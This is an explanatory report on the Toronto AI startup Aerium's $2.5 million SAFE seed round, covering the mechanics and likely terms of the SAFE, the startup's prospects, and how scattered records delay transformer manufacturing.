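# Aerium's $2.5 million seed round and its AI software for industrial manufacturers

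## What Aerium is and what it announced

Aerium is a Toronto company that makes software for industrial manufacturers and distributors. The software gathers a firm's records from the many places they are kept, then runs AI programs on them to monitor operations and take over some routine tasks. Adam Trotman, the chief executive, and Michael Dawes founded the company in 2025. On October 16, 2026, Aerium announced that it had raised $2.5 million USD ($3.6 million CAD) in a seed round, in which outside investors buy an early stake in a young company or the right to a stake later.

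Scott (2026) reported the details for BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, in *McKinsey alumni raise $2.5 million USD to build AI for industrial manufacturers*. The only publicly named investor is Gutter Capital, a New York venture capital firm that announced its third fund, of $75 million, in June (Gutter Capital, 2026). The rest of the money came from "strategic" angel investors, which usually means individuals who bring industry contacts or expertise as well as their own money. All of them invested through a simple agreement for future equity (SAFE), under which an investor pays now and receives shares later. The round closed in July, three months before the announcement.

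As of early December 2026, the BetaKit article appears to be the only press report on Aerium. It is based on an interview with Trotman, the chief executive, and includes no comment from customers. Most public information about the product therefore comes from Trotman and warrants the same caution as any founder's description of a new company.

A different company, Aerium Analytics Inc. of Calgary, also operates as "Aerium". It received the National Research Council funding listed for "Aerium" in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* records. That entry dates from 2022–23, before the Toronto company existed.

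### The founders and their first year

Trotman and Dawes are friends whose parents worked in manufacturing, and both were analysts in McKinsey & Company's Toronto office. According to Scott, they built software and agentic AI there for industrial clients, and left in 2025 because they wanted to do more technical work on their own. That experience is relevant, but consultants build for one client at a time, usually with the client's staff on hand to explain the data, whereas a software company has to make much the same product work at factories with different part numbers and spreadsheets.

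Aerium's first known backer was the Entrepreneurs Roundtable Accelerator (ERA) in New York, which gives young companies a small investment, advice and introductions to investors in return for a stake. On January 12, 2026, ERA (2026) named Aerium as one of 14 companies in its Winter 2026 class, a four-month program that invests $150,000 in each company for a 6% stake. The application deadline was November 3, 2025, according to *ERA NYC Winter 2026*, a listing by StartupIntros, an outside site. If Aerium applied by then, its founders were looking for outside money in the same year they left McKinsey.

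StartupIntros put ERA's acceptance rate at about 1%, with 10 to 15 places and as many as 2,000 applicants, so Aerium's founders impressed people who see a great many startups. ERA is a generalist program, though, and the same class included a company that predicts landslides and another that makes machines for hotel housekeepers. Nothing suggests that specialists in industrial purchasing examined Aerium's software before ERA admitted the company.

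The program ran through April. ERA also held an invitation-only demo day one morning in New York, where each company pitched in person to accredited investors (people and firms that meet US tests of wealth, income or financial expertise). Accelerators normally hold these events at or near the end of a program, so this one was probably in the spring, a few months before the July closing. It is not public whether Gutter Capital first met Aerium there.

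### The vocabulary of the factory office

Readers need some knowledge of how manufacturers keep records to follow Aerium's descriptions of its product. A manufacturer's central record is usually its ERP (enterprise resource planning) system, software that tracks orders, stock, purchases and accounts. Genius ERP, a Quebec product for small and mid-sized manufacturers, is a typical example. It handles production planning, inventory, accounting and shop-floor control, according to *Genius Solutions*, a page by the software developer Osedea about its work on the system.

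A bill of materials, or BOM, lists the quantities of parts and materials that go into one product. Lead time is the time between ordering a part and receiving it.

In an invented example, a firm wins an order for ten electrical transformers, due in 20 weeks. The BOM calls for three bushings (insulated fittings that carry a conductor through the tank wall) per transformer, so the order needs 30. The ERP system shows 12 in stock, so the buyer has to find 18 more. It also lists the supplier's lead time as 12 weeks. Assembly takes five weeks once the bushings arrive, so the job should take 17 weeks, leaving three to spare.

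Now suppose the supplier emailed a salesperson last month to say the lead time had risen to 16 weeks, and nobody entered the new figure in the ERP system. The job will actually take 21 weeks. The firm will therefore sign a contract that it is already set to miss by a week, even though the correct lead time is in the salesperson's inbox.

An AI agent might be useful in this sort of gap. An agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses and carries out steps with software tools to finish a task. It picks each step based on the result of the last one, whereas conventional automation follows a sequence that a programmer fixed in advance. In the transformer case, an agent might read the supplier's email, compare the new lead time with the delivery date, draft a request to a second supplier and send the draft to the buyer for approval.

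Another startup, Korso, sells agents for this type of work, and its launch notice illustrates what people in the business mean by "coordination". The examples in Y Combinator's *Korso* include chasing suppliers for delivery dates, processing requests for quotations, routing purchase orders for approval, and watching for orders that have gone off track. None of these tasks involves making anything. They are real tasks, but Korso's claim that they take up most of the week for operations, purchasing and customer-service teams is a seller's estimate.

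### Two descriptions of the product

Aerium has publicly described itself in two rather different ways. In January, ERA's class announcement described it as an "AI supply chain analyst" that automated supply chains "from BOM to buy" and identified what drove a customer's costs and where the customer could save. "BOM to buy" covers the work from a product's bill of materials (BOM), or parts list, to purchase orders to suppliers. In between, someone has to find out who sells each part, compare prices and lead times, and decide how many to order and when.

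The difficulty of this depends a good deal on the trade. In Altium's *Supply Chain Revolution*, an interview about the purchasing software company Cofactr, the guest called a BOM "pretty simple" in itself and said the difficulty was in the data around it. Electronics buyers can look up who stocks a component and in what quantity, though the data is not always correct or complete. Much less data is available for nuts and bolts. Aerium's target customers make equipment, specialty chemicals and metal parts, and many of their purchases are probably more like nuts and bolts than electronic components in this respect. If so, the software has to get most of its information about prices and suppliers from the customer's past orders and correspondence.

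ERA still used the label "AI supply chain analyst" for Aerium in its demo-day invitation. An undated directory entry at f4.fund has a similar emphasis, on price monitoring, automated purchasing and finding savings.

By October the description had broadened and no longer specifically mentioned purchasing. Trotman told BetaKit that Aerium was addressing "the coordination and visibility" problem of manufacturers and distributors. He said they cannot see "the full picture" of their own business because their information sits in Excel spreadsheets, in emails and in employees' heads. Scott said the software connects to a customer's existing systems, then gathers the data, cleans it and puts it in one place. Aerium then uses AI agents and custom machine learning models (programs that learn patterns from past data) to monitor operations and automate tasks. Trotman hopes Aerium will become the next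 Siemens, Honeywell or Emerson.

None of these sources explains the change. The product may have grown between January and October, perhaps because customers asked for more than help with buying. The founders may instead have kept much the same software and described it more broadly. Or the descriptions may differ because an accelerator's announcement gives each company two or three sentences, while an interview allows more.

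It would be useful to know which, because a purchasing tool is the easier of the two to judge. A customer can compare the prices it paid before and after, or count the hours its buyers spend on each order. The value of "visibility" is harder to measure. Learning three weeks early that a shipment will be late helps a manager, but how much depends on what the manager does about it.

Aerium did not repeat its January claim that it helped customers do "2-3x more work without adding headcount". The company did not say which tasks it had counted, how it had measured them or at how many firms, so the figure is best read as advertising.

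The October account is softer in tone about jobs but similar in substance. Trotman said the goal was to capture what employees know and make it easier for the people running the business to interpret, not to replace anyone's work. He pointed to retiring staff and limits on capacity. In both accounts, the software is meant to help a team produce more without growing. That may appeal to a manufacturer that cannot find a successor to a buyer with 30 years of supplier relationships in her head. Some customers may also use the software to avoid hiring people they could have found.

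### Customers, staff and what remains undisclosed

Aerium has deployed its software with "a handful of customers", Scott reported, including a global manufacturer of electrical transformers, the equipment that raises or lowers voltage on a power grid. Aerium did not name the manufacturer. A global manufacturer is a notable customer for a company about a year old, but Aerium has not said whether "deployed" means, for example, a paid contract across several plants or a free trial with one purchasing team.

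As of October, Aerium had recently hired its first employee, which suggests that the two founders built the early product and raised the money more or less alone. They planned to hire a few forward-deployed engineers before the end of 2026. These engineers work for the vendor but alongside the customer, connecting the software to the customer's systems and adapting it to how the customer operates. Aerium wants to hire them before a sales team, which may mean that each new installation still takes a fair amount of skilled labor.

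Aerium has not disclosed its revenue or prices, so outsiders can't tell whether its handful of customers makes it a viable business yet. It also hasn't named those customers, so outsiders can't ask them how the software performs.

Aerium also has not published any measured results, such as hours saved, late orders avoided or money recovered on purchases. A before-and-after comparison from one plant, with the method described, would be more informative than the January claim.

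Aerium has not said which AI models it uses. This is a guess, but it could be renting a general-purpose language model from a large developer and adding its own connections and instructions, as many young companies in this field do. The "custom" machine learning models might then be small forecasting programs fitted to each customer's data. The choice of models would affect what the software costs to run and where a customer's prices and supplier terms go when an agent reads them, which purchasing departments are likely to ask about early.

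Aerium has also not disclosed its valuation. It has published the amount it raised but not the share of the company that the new investors can expect to receive.

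## How the $2.5 million was raised

Aerium's seed investors signed a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), so they have paid for shares that they don't yet own. The number they receive depends on the SAFE's terms, which Aerium has not published, and on what happens to the company next. Most startups use standard forms from Y Combinator, the California accelerator where Carolynn Levy created the SAFE in 2013, according to Y Combinator's *The SAFE*. Those forms show how the deal probably works, and data on other startups give a rough idea of its price.

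### From cash to shares

The investor and the company first agree on an amount and, usually, a valuation cap, which is the highest company value at which the money will convert into shares. They then sign, and the investor sends the money. According to Y Combinator's *Quick Start Guide*, nothing further happens until one of a few events occurs. Unlike a convertible note, the type of loan that SAFEs largely replaced, a SAFE carries no interest and has no repayment date.

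Everyone hopes for a priced round, in which the company sells new shares at an agreed price. The SAFE then converts automatically into preferred shares for the investor, however small the round. If someone buys the company, preferred shareholders collect their money before founders and employees do.

The investor gets the number of shares the money would buy at the cap or at the new investors' price, whichever is larger. In a simple example from Carta's *In the pre-seed market, valuation caps on new SAFEs keep getting bigger* (2026), a fund invests $1 million with a $10 million cap. If the priced round values the company at $100 million, the fund gets 10%, before counting the new investors' shares. If the round values the company at $5 million, the cap has no effect and the fund gets 20%.

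If the company is sold before any priced round, the investor receives either the original investment or the share of the proceeds that converting at the cap would have brought, whichever is larger. In one of Y Combinator's examples, an investor holds an $800,000 SAFE with an $8 million cap. If the company sells for $10 million, the investor receives about $1 million. In a $3 million sale, converting would bring only about $300,000, so the investor takes back the $800,000.

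If the company closes, the investor is entitled to the original sum, but only after the company has paid its lenders and other creditors. A software startup that closes because it ran out of cash is unlikely to have much left.

### Pre-money and post-money caps

A cap can refer to the company's value before or after the SAFE money goes in. The original 2013 form used a pre-money cap, which made it hard for investors to know what share of the company they had bought, because each SAFE investor's shares reduced the others' percentages. In Y Combinator's example, an investor puts in $500,000 at a $4.5 million pre-money cap. With no other SAFEs, that would buy 10% of the company ($500,000 out of $5 million). If the company had already raised $250,000 at a lower cap, and then raised another $1.5 million on the same terms as the investor, the share would be about 7%.

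In 2018 Y Combinator released a post-money form, in which the cap includes all the money raised on SAFEs but not the money from the later priced round. The calculation is then one division:

**ownership = investment ÷ post-money valuation cap**

On this form, $500,000 at a $5.5 million cap buys about 9% of the company, however much it raises on other SAFEs. The founders and other existing shareholders absorb the dilution from those SAFEs. The percentage is a minimum, because a low valuation in the priced round would increase it. It is measured just before the new investors' shares dilute everyone.

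At a $15 million post-money cap, $2.5 million would buy 16.7% of Aerium. At a $15 million pre-money cap, it would buy about 14.3% ($2.5 million out of $17.5 million), ignoring other SAFEs and employee options.

Aerium has not said which form of SAFE it used, but post-money is more likely. About 91% of SAFEs in the second quarter of 2026 were post-money, up from around 43% at the start of the decade, according to Carta's *Pre-money vs. post-money SAFEs* (2026). Y Combinator's *Download the Safe* offers only a post-money version for companies formed in Canada. Aerium may have incorporated there or, like many startups with American investors, in Delaware.

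### What ERA's terms imply

The terms of Aerium's earlier investment from ERA are clearer. ERA's standard investment is $150,000 for 6% on a post-money SAFE, which implies a valuation cap of $2.5 million.

ERA's terms, which it offered to every startup in the class, valued the whole company at $2.5 million. That figure is unrelated to the $2.5 million in cash that later investors put into Aerium in July. The July cap cannot also have been $2.5 million, at least on a post-money SAFE, because raising that amount at that cap would sell 100% of the company, on top of ERA's 6%. Even a $5 million cap would have promised 56% of Aerium to ERA and the seed investors together, so the July cap was probably a good deal higher.

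### An illustration with a $15 million cap

This example assumes that the July SAFE had a post-money cap of $15 million. **Aerium has not disclosed the actual cap.** The example also assumes that ERA's $150,000 was separate from the $2.5 million, that both SAFEs convert at their caps, and that the company creates no new employee share pool. Aerium then sells 20% of the company to new investors in a later priced round, which reduces every earlier holder's percentage by a fifth. The table also gives the result for a $10 million cap.

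| Holder | $15M cap, before priced round | $15M cap, after | $10M cap, before priced round | $10M cap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed investors | 16.7% | 13.3% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| ERA | 6.0% | 4.8% | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| Founders, employees and everyone else | 77.3% | 61.9% | 69.0% | 55.2% |
| Priced-round investors | – | 20.0% | – | 20.0% |

With the lower cap, the founders and employees own 6.7 percentage points less after the priced round, and the seed investors own 6.7 points more. ERA's share is the same in both cases.

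The investors pay different prices per share. If the founders and employees hold 10 million shares, and the $15 million cap applies, those shares are 77.3% of the total after conversion, so the total is about 12.93 million. The seed investors receive about 2.16 million shares at an effective price of $1.16 each, and ERA receives about 780,000 at 19 cents each. If the new investors pay $5 million for their 20%, they pay about $1.55 a share. ERA's price is far lower because it invested first and received its shares partly in return for its program.

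A disappointing priced round would hurt the founders even with the higher cap. If the new investors valued Aerium at $10 million before their own money went in, the seed investors would convert at the new investors' price and hold 25% before the new money and 20% after it, the same as with a $10 million cap.

Priced rounds usually include a new employee share pool, which would also change the figures. If the company created a 10% pool and sold 20% in the round, the seed investors would end with 11.7%, ERA with 4.2%, and the founders and other existing holders with 54.1%.

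### How the round compares with others

A $15 million cap is a reasonable guess for a round of this size. Most of the evidence comes from Carta, which makes software that startups use to track who owns their shares. Shad (2026), in *State of Pre-Seed 2025 in review*, put the median cap in 2025 at about $15 million for rounds of $1 million to $2.5 million. For SAFEs larger than $2.5 million, Carta reported a median of $35 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 40% in a year. Aerium's round falls on the boundary between these bands, and the choice of band matters because a $35 million cap would give the seed investors only 7.1% of the company.

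The lower band fits Aerium better. The upper band, "larger than $2.5 million," strictly excludes a round of exactly that amount, although Aerium may have rounded its figure. The upper band also has no ceiling, so much bigger rounds raise its median. Walker (2025), in *Pre-Revenue Pre-Seed Startups Are Not Raising at Wild Valuations*, used finer steps and found median caps of $12–13 million for companies raising $2 million and $15–20 million for those raising $3 million. Aerium's raise is halfway between those two amounts, though caps have risen since then.

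Another rule of thumb gives a similar cap. Startups usually sell about 20% of the company in a seed round, whatever the round's size, according to *Definitive US Startup Fundraising Benchmarks for 2025* (Walker, 2025). Selling 20% for $2.5 million implies a cap of $12.5 million.

Several investors shared Aerium's round, as is normal. In the second quarter the average SAFE or convertible note was only $276,000, and the few deals above $2.5 million typically combined ten or more, according to Carta's *State of Pre-Seed* (2026). Shad counts all the SAFEs and notes that a company issues at the same cap as one round. If Gutter Capital and the angel investors had the same cap, the right figure to look up is the $2.5 million total, not each investor's part. If some of the angels invested earlier at a lower cap, Carta would count two rounds.

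Carta uses "pre-seed" for anything a company raises on SAFEs or notes before its first priced round, whereas Aerium calls its financing a seed round. Walker (2026), in *SAFE Benchmarks for Startups Raising in 2025*, would also call a raise above $2 million "seed". Under either name, Aerium raised more than most companies do at this stage. The first-quarter edition of Carta's *State of Pre-Seed* (2026) reports that rounds of $1 million to $2.5 million made up 18% of the pre-seed total in the first quarter of 2026, down from 24% three years earlier, as smaller rounds became more common.

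Wilson Sonsini's *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026), which covers the law firm's own deals, shows the median SAFE cap falling from $20 million in 2025 to $15 million in the first half of 2026, while caps in Carta's data were rising. The difference is probably due to smaller raises, which carry lower caps. The median amount raised on SAFEs in the firm's data dropped from about $1 million for much of 2025 to $240,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Carta compares rounds of similar size.

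A bigger problem with applying Carta's figures to Aerium is that they cover only US startups, which excludes Toronto. Walker also advises founders outside San Francisco to adjust the medians down. On the other hand, Aerium sells AI software and has a New York investor, and AI companies have taken about half of all US pre-seed dollars this year. A cap between $10 million and $20 million would be unsurprising, and would give the seed investors between 12.5% and 25% before a priced round.

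### The case for and against a SAFE

Founders like SAFEs because they are quick. A SAFE is a single document, and the cap is usually the only term to negotiate, which keeps legal fees down. The company can also sign with each investor when that investor is ready, instead of arranging one closing for everybody. This probably helped Trotman and Dawes, who had several investors and no employees to work on the product while they raised money.

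Founders risk selling more of the company than they meant to, a little at a time. Each new post-money SAFE dilutes the founders and other shareholders, but not earlier SAFE investors. In the illustration, ERA keeps its 6% after July's investment, while the combined share of the founders and other shareholders falls from 94% to 77.3%. According to Carta, the median founding team keeps about 56% of its company after a seed round and about 36% after a Series A, typically the next priced round.

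Investors get a minimum percentage that they can calculate on the day they sign, and some protection if the company sells cheaply. But the standard SAFE doesn't give them the board seat, veto rights and regular information that often come with a priced round. They can't demand repayment, and they can't resell the SAFE to an outsider without the company's consent. Larger investors sometimes negotiate a side letter giving them the right to buy enough shares in the next priced round to maintain their percentage. Whether Gutter Capital has one is not public.

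The SAFE might also never convert. If Aerium's customers paid enough to cover its costs, the founders might decide not to sell more shares, and the SAFE would remain outstanding. The business would be doing well, but its investors would own no shares and have no date on which to expect any. They accept this risk partly because most startups that raise venture capital intend to raise more.

*State of Pre-Seed* (Shad, 2026) argues that SAFEs make most sense when a formal valuation would rest on very little information. Later on, a priced round brings more transparency and better governance. In July, Aerium was about a year old and had not announced any employees, so a formal valuation would have been mostly guesswork. Its choice of a SAFE was also conventional. Shad found that 77% of early-stage deals used SAFEs, as did most rounds of $3 million to $4 million.

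### Gutter Capital

Gutter Capital, the only named investor in the round, is a small firm that makes few investments each year and helps run the companies it backs. Dan Teran and James Gettinger founded it in 2021. Teran had co-founded and led Managed by Q, a New York startup later sold to WeWork. Gettinger is a computer scientist who once played poker and fantasy sports professionally. The two made more than 110 angel investments together before raising their first fund.

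At $75 million, Fund III is considerably larger than Gutter Capital's first two funds, which were $25 million and $44 million according to Upstarts Media's *Meet Elbow Grease, New York’s Scrappiest, Most Promising Startup Accelerator*. Neither Gutter Capital nor Aerium has disclosed how much of the $2.5 million came from the firm, or from which fund. The entire $2.5 million would be about 3% of Fund III.

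According to Gutter Capital's announcement of the fund, the firm's head of talent, Richard Hughes, has recruited over 100 people for its companies, and its head of product, Vince Li, works on their software and design. Aerium most obviously needs help with recruiting, since it plans to hire several engineers in a short time. However, the firm does much of its work with founders in person at its office in New York's Chinatown, and Aerium is in Toronto. The partners' accelerator also competes with Aerium for their time, and Teran told Upstarts Media that the partners' capacity was the biggest risk to the accelerator.

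Gutter Capital claims, citing benchmarks from Cambridge Associates and Carta, that its first two funds rank in the top quarter of funds of their age and that its companies are twice as likely as others to progress from a seed round to a Series A. It attributes this to its hands-on approach. Funds this young have usually sold few of their holdings, so their rankings depend heavily on estimated values. Its companies might also reach a Series A more often because the firm chose them well, rather than because of the help it gave them.

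The firm's accelerator, Elbow Grease, is separate from ERA, and no public source connects Aerium with it. Elbow Grease gave each company in its first batch $300,000 for a 9% stake, which implies a valuation of about $3.3 million per company. That batch ran in early 2026, while Aerium was in ERA's program, and Aerium was not among the eight companies that Upstarts Media named in it. The second batch began in September, after Aerium's round had closed.

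### How long the money might last

If Aerium hires three engineers, as a reading of the "few more" in Scott's report, it will have six people, including the founders and the first employee. Assuming each costs $150,000 a year, including taxes and benefits, payroll would be $900,000 a year, and the $2.5 million would last about 33 months before counting revenue or other costs.

The cost per person is the weakest part of this estimate. At the exchange rate in Aerium's announcement, $150,000 is about $216,000 Canadian, which may be high for a young company in Toronto. At $110,000 per person a year, the round would fund the same six people for about 3.8 years.

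Aerium also has to pay for computing and lawyers, and probably for a fair amount of travel to customers' plants. If those costs added $300,000 a year to the six-person payroll, the money would last 25 months. If the company grew to ten people at $150,000 each, payroll alone would use up the $2.5 million in 20 months. ERA's earlier $150,000, if any of it remains, would add at most two months to the six-person estimate.

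Most of these figures meet or exceed the 18 to 24 months of runway that Long's *Top Pre-Seed VC Funds* recommends founders raise at this stage. But a company negotiates badly when it is almost out of cash, so Aerium would need to start raising its next round well before then. If it spent at the six-person rate from July 2026 and reserved the last nine months for fundraising, it would have until about July 2028 to produce results that could persuade new investors.

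## How manufacturers lose track of parts, prices and orders

Aerium's business is based on the claim that its customers already have most of the information they need, but in places where the people who need it can't see it. The easiest way to examine that claim is to follow one order through a firm.

### From quotation to production

The invented order for ten transformers could come from a customer building a data center. The table shows a typical path for such an order. Small firms combine some of the jobs in the table, and large firms divide them further.

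| Step | Who has the information | Where they keep it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Salesperson, cost estimator | Email, costing spreadsheet | The spreadsheet contains an old copper price |
| Bill of materials | Design engineer | Design software, then the ERP system | The engineer changes a part on the drawing but not in the ERP system |
| Stock check | Stores staff | ERP system, shelf labels, memory | Some of the listed stock is damaged or promised to another job |
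| Supplier quotes | Buyer | Email, PDFs, comparison spreadsheet | The buyer copies the price but not its expiry date |
| Purchase order | Buyer, supplier | ERP system, email | The supplier confirms a later date, and the planner never hears of it |
| Delivery | Receiving clerk, quality inspector | Packing slip, ERP system, inspection log | The clerk records a full delivery, and the inspector later rejects four parts |
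| Production | Planner, shop supervisor | Planner's spreadsheet, whiteboard | The planner starts a job that lacks a part |

An outdated price costs money even if it delays nothing. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) lists the quantities of material in several kinds of electrical equipment. By its figures, ten data-center transformers, each with a capacity of 2.5 megavolt-amperes, contain about seven tons of copper. Suppose the estimator's spreadsheet has copper wire at $12,000 a ton, but the firm's buyer knows the supplier now charges $13,500. The firm would quote $10,500 too little, losing about an eighth of the profit on an order that should have earned $80,000.

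A changed part can do more damage, because everyone who handles the order afterwards may work from the wrong list. Suppose the customer asks in week three for bushings with a higher voltage rating. The design engineer revises the drawing and emails the project manager, but the BOM in the ERP system still lists the old bushing. The buyer orders 18 of the old bushings, the supplier ships them on time and the clerk records them correctly. The job looks on schedule until about week 15, when an assembler compares the part with the drawing and finds that it is the wrong one.

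The 12 bushings on the firm's shelf are also wrong, so it now needs 30 new ones, which take another 12 weeks to arrive. The transformers were due in week 20. Everybody did their job properly apart from one missed update.

### Why ERP systems have not solved this

An ERP system has a field for nearly every fact in the table, but it holds only what people enter. The person who learns of a change is often not the one who benefits from recording it. When a buyer reads that a delivery will be late, for example, entering the new date in the ERP system mainly helps the planner, because the buyer already knows it.

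Suppliers could enter the change themselves, and some large manufacturers require this through a web portal or an automatic data link. A small manufacturer rarely has enough influence over a steel mill to require it. The supplier also has many other customers, each with a different system, and email works for all of them.

Workers also record inventory changes late. When a truck is waiting at the dock, the clerk unloads it first and may not do the paperwork until the end of the shift. In the meantime, a planner can order parts that are already in the building. Or a worker takes a part for an urgent repair and doesn't record it until the next day, and before then a salesperson promises the same part to a customer.

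Free-text fields cause a different problem. One employee might describe a part as "BUSHING 25KV 600A" and another as "HV bshg, porcelain, 25 kV". A search for one description will miss the other, so the firm may buy something it already has. Comment boxes are worse because a conventional ERP system can't act on a note like "Customer will accept aluminum windings", which helps only the people who happen to read it.

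Acquisitions make these problems worse. A manufacturer that buys a competitor also gets the competitor's ERP system, with its own part numbers, supplier codes and units of measurement. Moving both businesses onto one system is expensive and can interrupt production, so many groups keep both systems for years. Two plants may then buy the same bushing from the same supplier at different prices without anyone noticing. Aerium's transformer customer, a global manufacturer, might well have several systems, though nothing about its records is public.

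Planners respond to these problems by keeping their own spreadsheets. An ERP system typically schedules work using a standard lead time for each part, but a planner might know that one supplier is always two weeks late and that one winding machine struggles with thick wire. She exports the schedule and corrects it by hand, and within days it no longer matches the official version. Her spreadsheet is often more accurate, which makes it hard to abolish. But other people find it difficult to use, and when she retires, the company may lose her reasons for the corrections.

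Trotman's account of scattered information is therefore plausible. But it doesn't measure how much time or money manufacturers lose this way, and he sells software meant to fix the problem. Surveys by software vendors call for similar caution, since the vendor picks the questions and often the respondents.

### What goes into a transformer

Transformer manufacturing is a good test of Trotman's diagnosis because it is the only trade in which Aerium has reported a customer. A transformer has coils of copper or aluminum wire around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil magnetizes the core, which produces a different voltage in the other coil. Paper, pressboard and, in most large units, oil insulate the coils.

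The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, which has its crystals aligned so that it magnetizes easily in one direction. Few mills make it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026), one domestic supplier provides 95% of the steel for US-made cores in distribution transformers, the smaller units near homes and businesses. Half to three-quarters of the cores in American-assembled units come from abroad.

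Costs can also change suddenly. The US government ended several countries' exemptions from its steel tariffs in February 2025 and doubled the rate to 50% in June. In August, it extended that rate to transformer cores and put a 50% tariff on some copper products. A costing spreadsheet from that spring would have been out of date by the fall.

Transformers also vary widely. In *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a US Department of Energy presentation, Pereira (2026) estimated that manufacturers make only about 1.3 large power transformers per design. Distribution transformers come in more than 80,000 configurations. One manufacturer of pole-mounted units offers 18 sizes and 12 input voltages, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of executives who advise the US president.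 That makes 216 combinations before the customer chooses an output voltage.

So nearly every large transformer needs its own BOM, and the engineers, buyers and planners can make the mistakes in the table each time. In a factory that makes the same pump all year, someone finds an error in the parts list in the first week and corrects it for good. A transformer factory may never build the same design again, so correcting its BOM may not help with later orders.

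### Waits, prices and shortages

Buyers now wait far longer for large transformers than they did before the pandemic. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, a Fortune article from November, reported that waits had quadrupled in four years, from about six months to more than two years. That figure may be out of date for smaller units, because the Congressional Research Service attributes a very similar one to a federal laboratory's February 2024 report on distribution transformers, and waits for those have since fallen sharply.

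Most of the detailed figures come from surveys by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie, as summarized in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. Reuters' *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026) includes a PwC consultant's more recent estimate for the largest units. The generator step-up transformers in the table connect power plants to the transmission grid.

| Type of transformer | Wait | Period | Reported by |
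|---|---|---|---|
| Large power and generator step-up | 30–60 weeks | Before the pandemic | Power Magazine |
| Power, average | 128 weeks | Second quarter of 2025 | Power Magazine |
| Generator step-up, average | 144 weeks | Second quarter of 2025 | Power Magazine |
| Some high-capacity units | Up to 4 years | May 2026 | Reuters |
| Distribution | About 2 years | 2024 | Congressional Research Service |
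| Distribution | 30 weeks | Second quarter of 2025 | Congressional Research Service |

An engineering consultant told Reuters that prices have risen by about 80% in five years. The Congressional Research Service puts the rise at about 40% from 2020 to 2024, after inflation. The figures are compatible because they cover different periods and the higher one does not appear to be adjusted for inflation.

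Materials explain only part of the increase. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reported that manufacturers' margins on power transformers had quadrupled. A manufacturer in that position probably cares more about finishing more transformers than about cutting its purchasing costs by 2%, but it also needs to price them properly. A firm that quotes a fixed price today for delivery in two and a half years has to guess what copper will cost by then, so many contracts tie the price to a metals index.

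Demand has grown from several sources at once, but the available figures measure different things and can't be combined into a neat breakdown. US demand for generator step-up transformers rose 274% between 2019 and 2025. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* attributes this to renewable energy, because each new wind or solar project needs such a transformer. Demand for substation transformers rose 116%.

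Data centers are growing fastest now. They could account for as much as two-thirds of the coming shortfall in grid equipment, Tuddenham reported. Wood Mackenzie expects the US market for data centers' electrical equipment to grow from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030, according to *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026).

Utilities also have to replace old equipment. Wood Mackenzie estimates that more than half of US distribution transformers, roughly 40 million, are past their expected service life. Figures for the age of large transformers are less reliable. Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet* traced the widely quoted average of 38 to 40 years to estimates industry participants gave at a 2011 trade hearing.

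Analysts also disagree about the size of the shortage. Wood Mackenzie estimated that US supply in 2025 would fall 30% short of demand for power transformers and 10% short for distribution transformers. Yao and Dvorkin's model projects no shortage of grid transformers until 2030, when the gap reaches 14.5% if electricity demand grows quickly, or 25% if a trade disruption also cuts off materials. They count data-center transformers separately and project a shortage of about 50% in 2027 even with moderate growth.

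Much of the disagreement comes from what they measured. Yao and Dvorkin asked whether there would be enough raw material, because manufacturers keep data on factory capacity private. Their model allocates scarce metal to grid transformers first. If there is enough copper and steel for grid transformers today and customers still wait more than two years, the cause is probably later in the supply chain, in factories, workers and specialized inputs. Electrical steel could easily be one of those inputs, since the model doesn't distinguish it from other steel.

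### Which delays better information could shorten

Most of a two-year wait is time spent in a queue for a place in the factory, and better records do not add factory capacity. When the US Government Accountability Office studied distribution transformers, suppliers said production was limited mainly by the size of their factories and the need to hire and train workers, according to the Congressional Research Service. New plants take years to build. Hitachi Energy's $457 million factory in Virginia is due to open in 2028, and the consultant who spoke to Reuters doubted that current expansions would fully close the gap within five years.

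Better information might still help a full factory to produce more. For example, a hypothetical plant that finishes 100 large transformers a year and has 200 on order would have a two-year wait for new customers. If missing parts left its assembly bays idle 10% of the time and better records halved that, output would rise to nearly 106 a year and the wait would fall by five to six weeks. Customers would hardly notice, but the manufacturer would sell five or six more transformers a year from the same building, at today's margins.

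This only works if assembly is the bottleneck. If the test bay is already busy around the clock, the extra transformers will just wait to be tested.

The benefit also depends on what the factory makes. Aerium has not said whether its customer builds large power transformers, distribution transformers or both. If a late bushing adds four weeks, that matters a good deal to a buyer waiting 30 weeks for a distribution transformer, but much less to one waiting 144 weeks for a large power transformer. The longer wait also gives the manufacturer more time to notice the problem and recover.

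Material shortages are harder to fix with information. If the mill has no electrical steel to sell until spring, a planner who learns this in January instead of March still can't buy any, but she can move another job forward or warn the customer before it books a crane and crew. An alert could also prompt her to look for the steel at the firm's other plants.

Design and approval look more promising. Before the pandemic, when waits ranged from 30 to 60 weeks, the shorter ones were partly for designs that a factory had already built many times. An engineer who could quickly find an old design close to the new request might save weeks of drawing and start from a BOM whose errors had already been corrected. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council's draft describes a potentially larger gain from standard designs, which one large manufacturer said could raise output at its existing plants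 by "a significant factor". Utilities would have to give up some of their custom specifications, and a manufacturer's software can't make them do that.

Patrick Tarver, who brokers transformers for several factories, goes further and says there is no shortage. He told Power Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer within 12 to 14 months, and blamed longer waits on utilities' approved-vendor lists and internal hierarchies. He has an interest in saying so, since he adds 12% to 15% to the factory's price. His estimate also starts when the customer approves the initial drawings, so it leaves out some of the buyer's wait. Still, if he is partly right, some of the delay comes from poor information among buyers, which software inside a manufacturer wouldn't correct.

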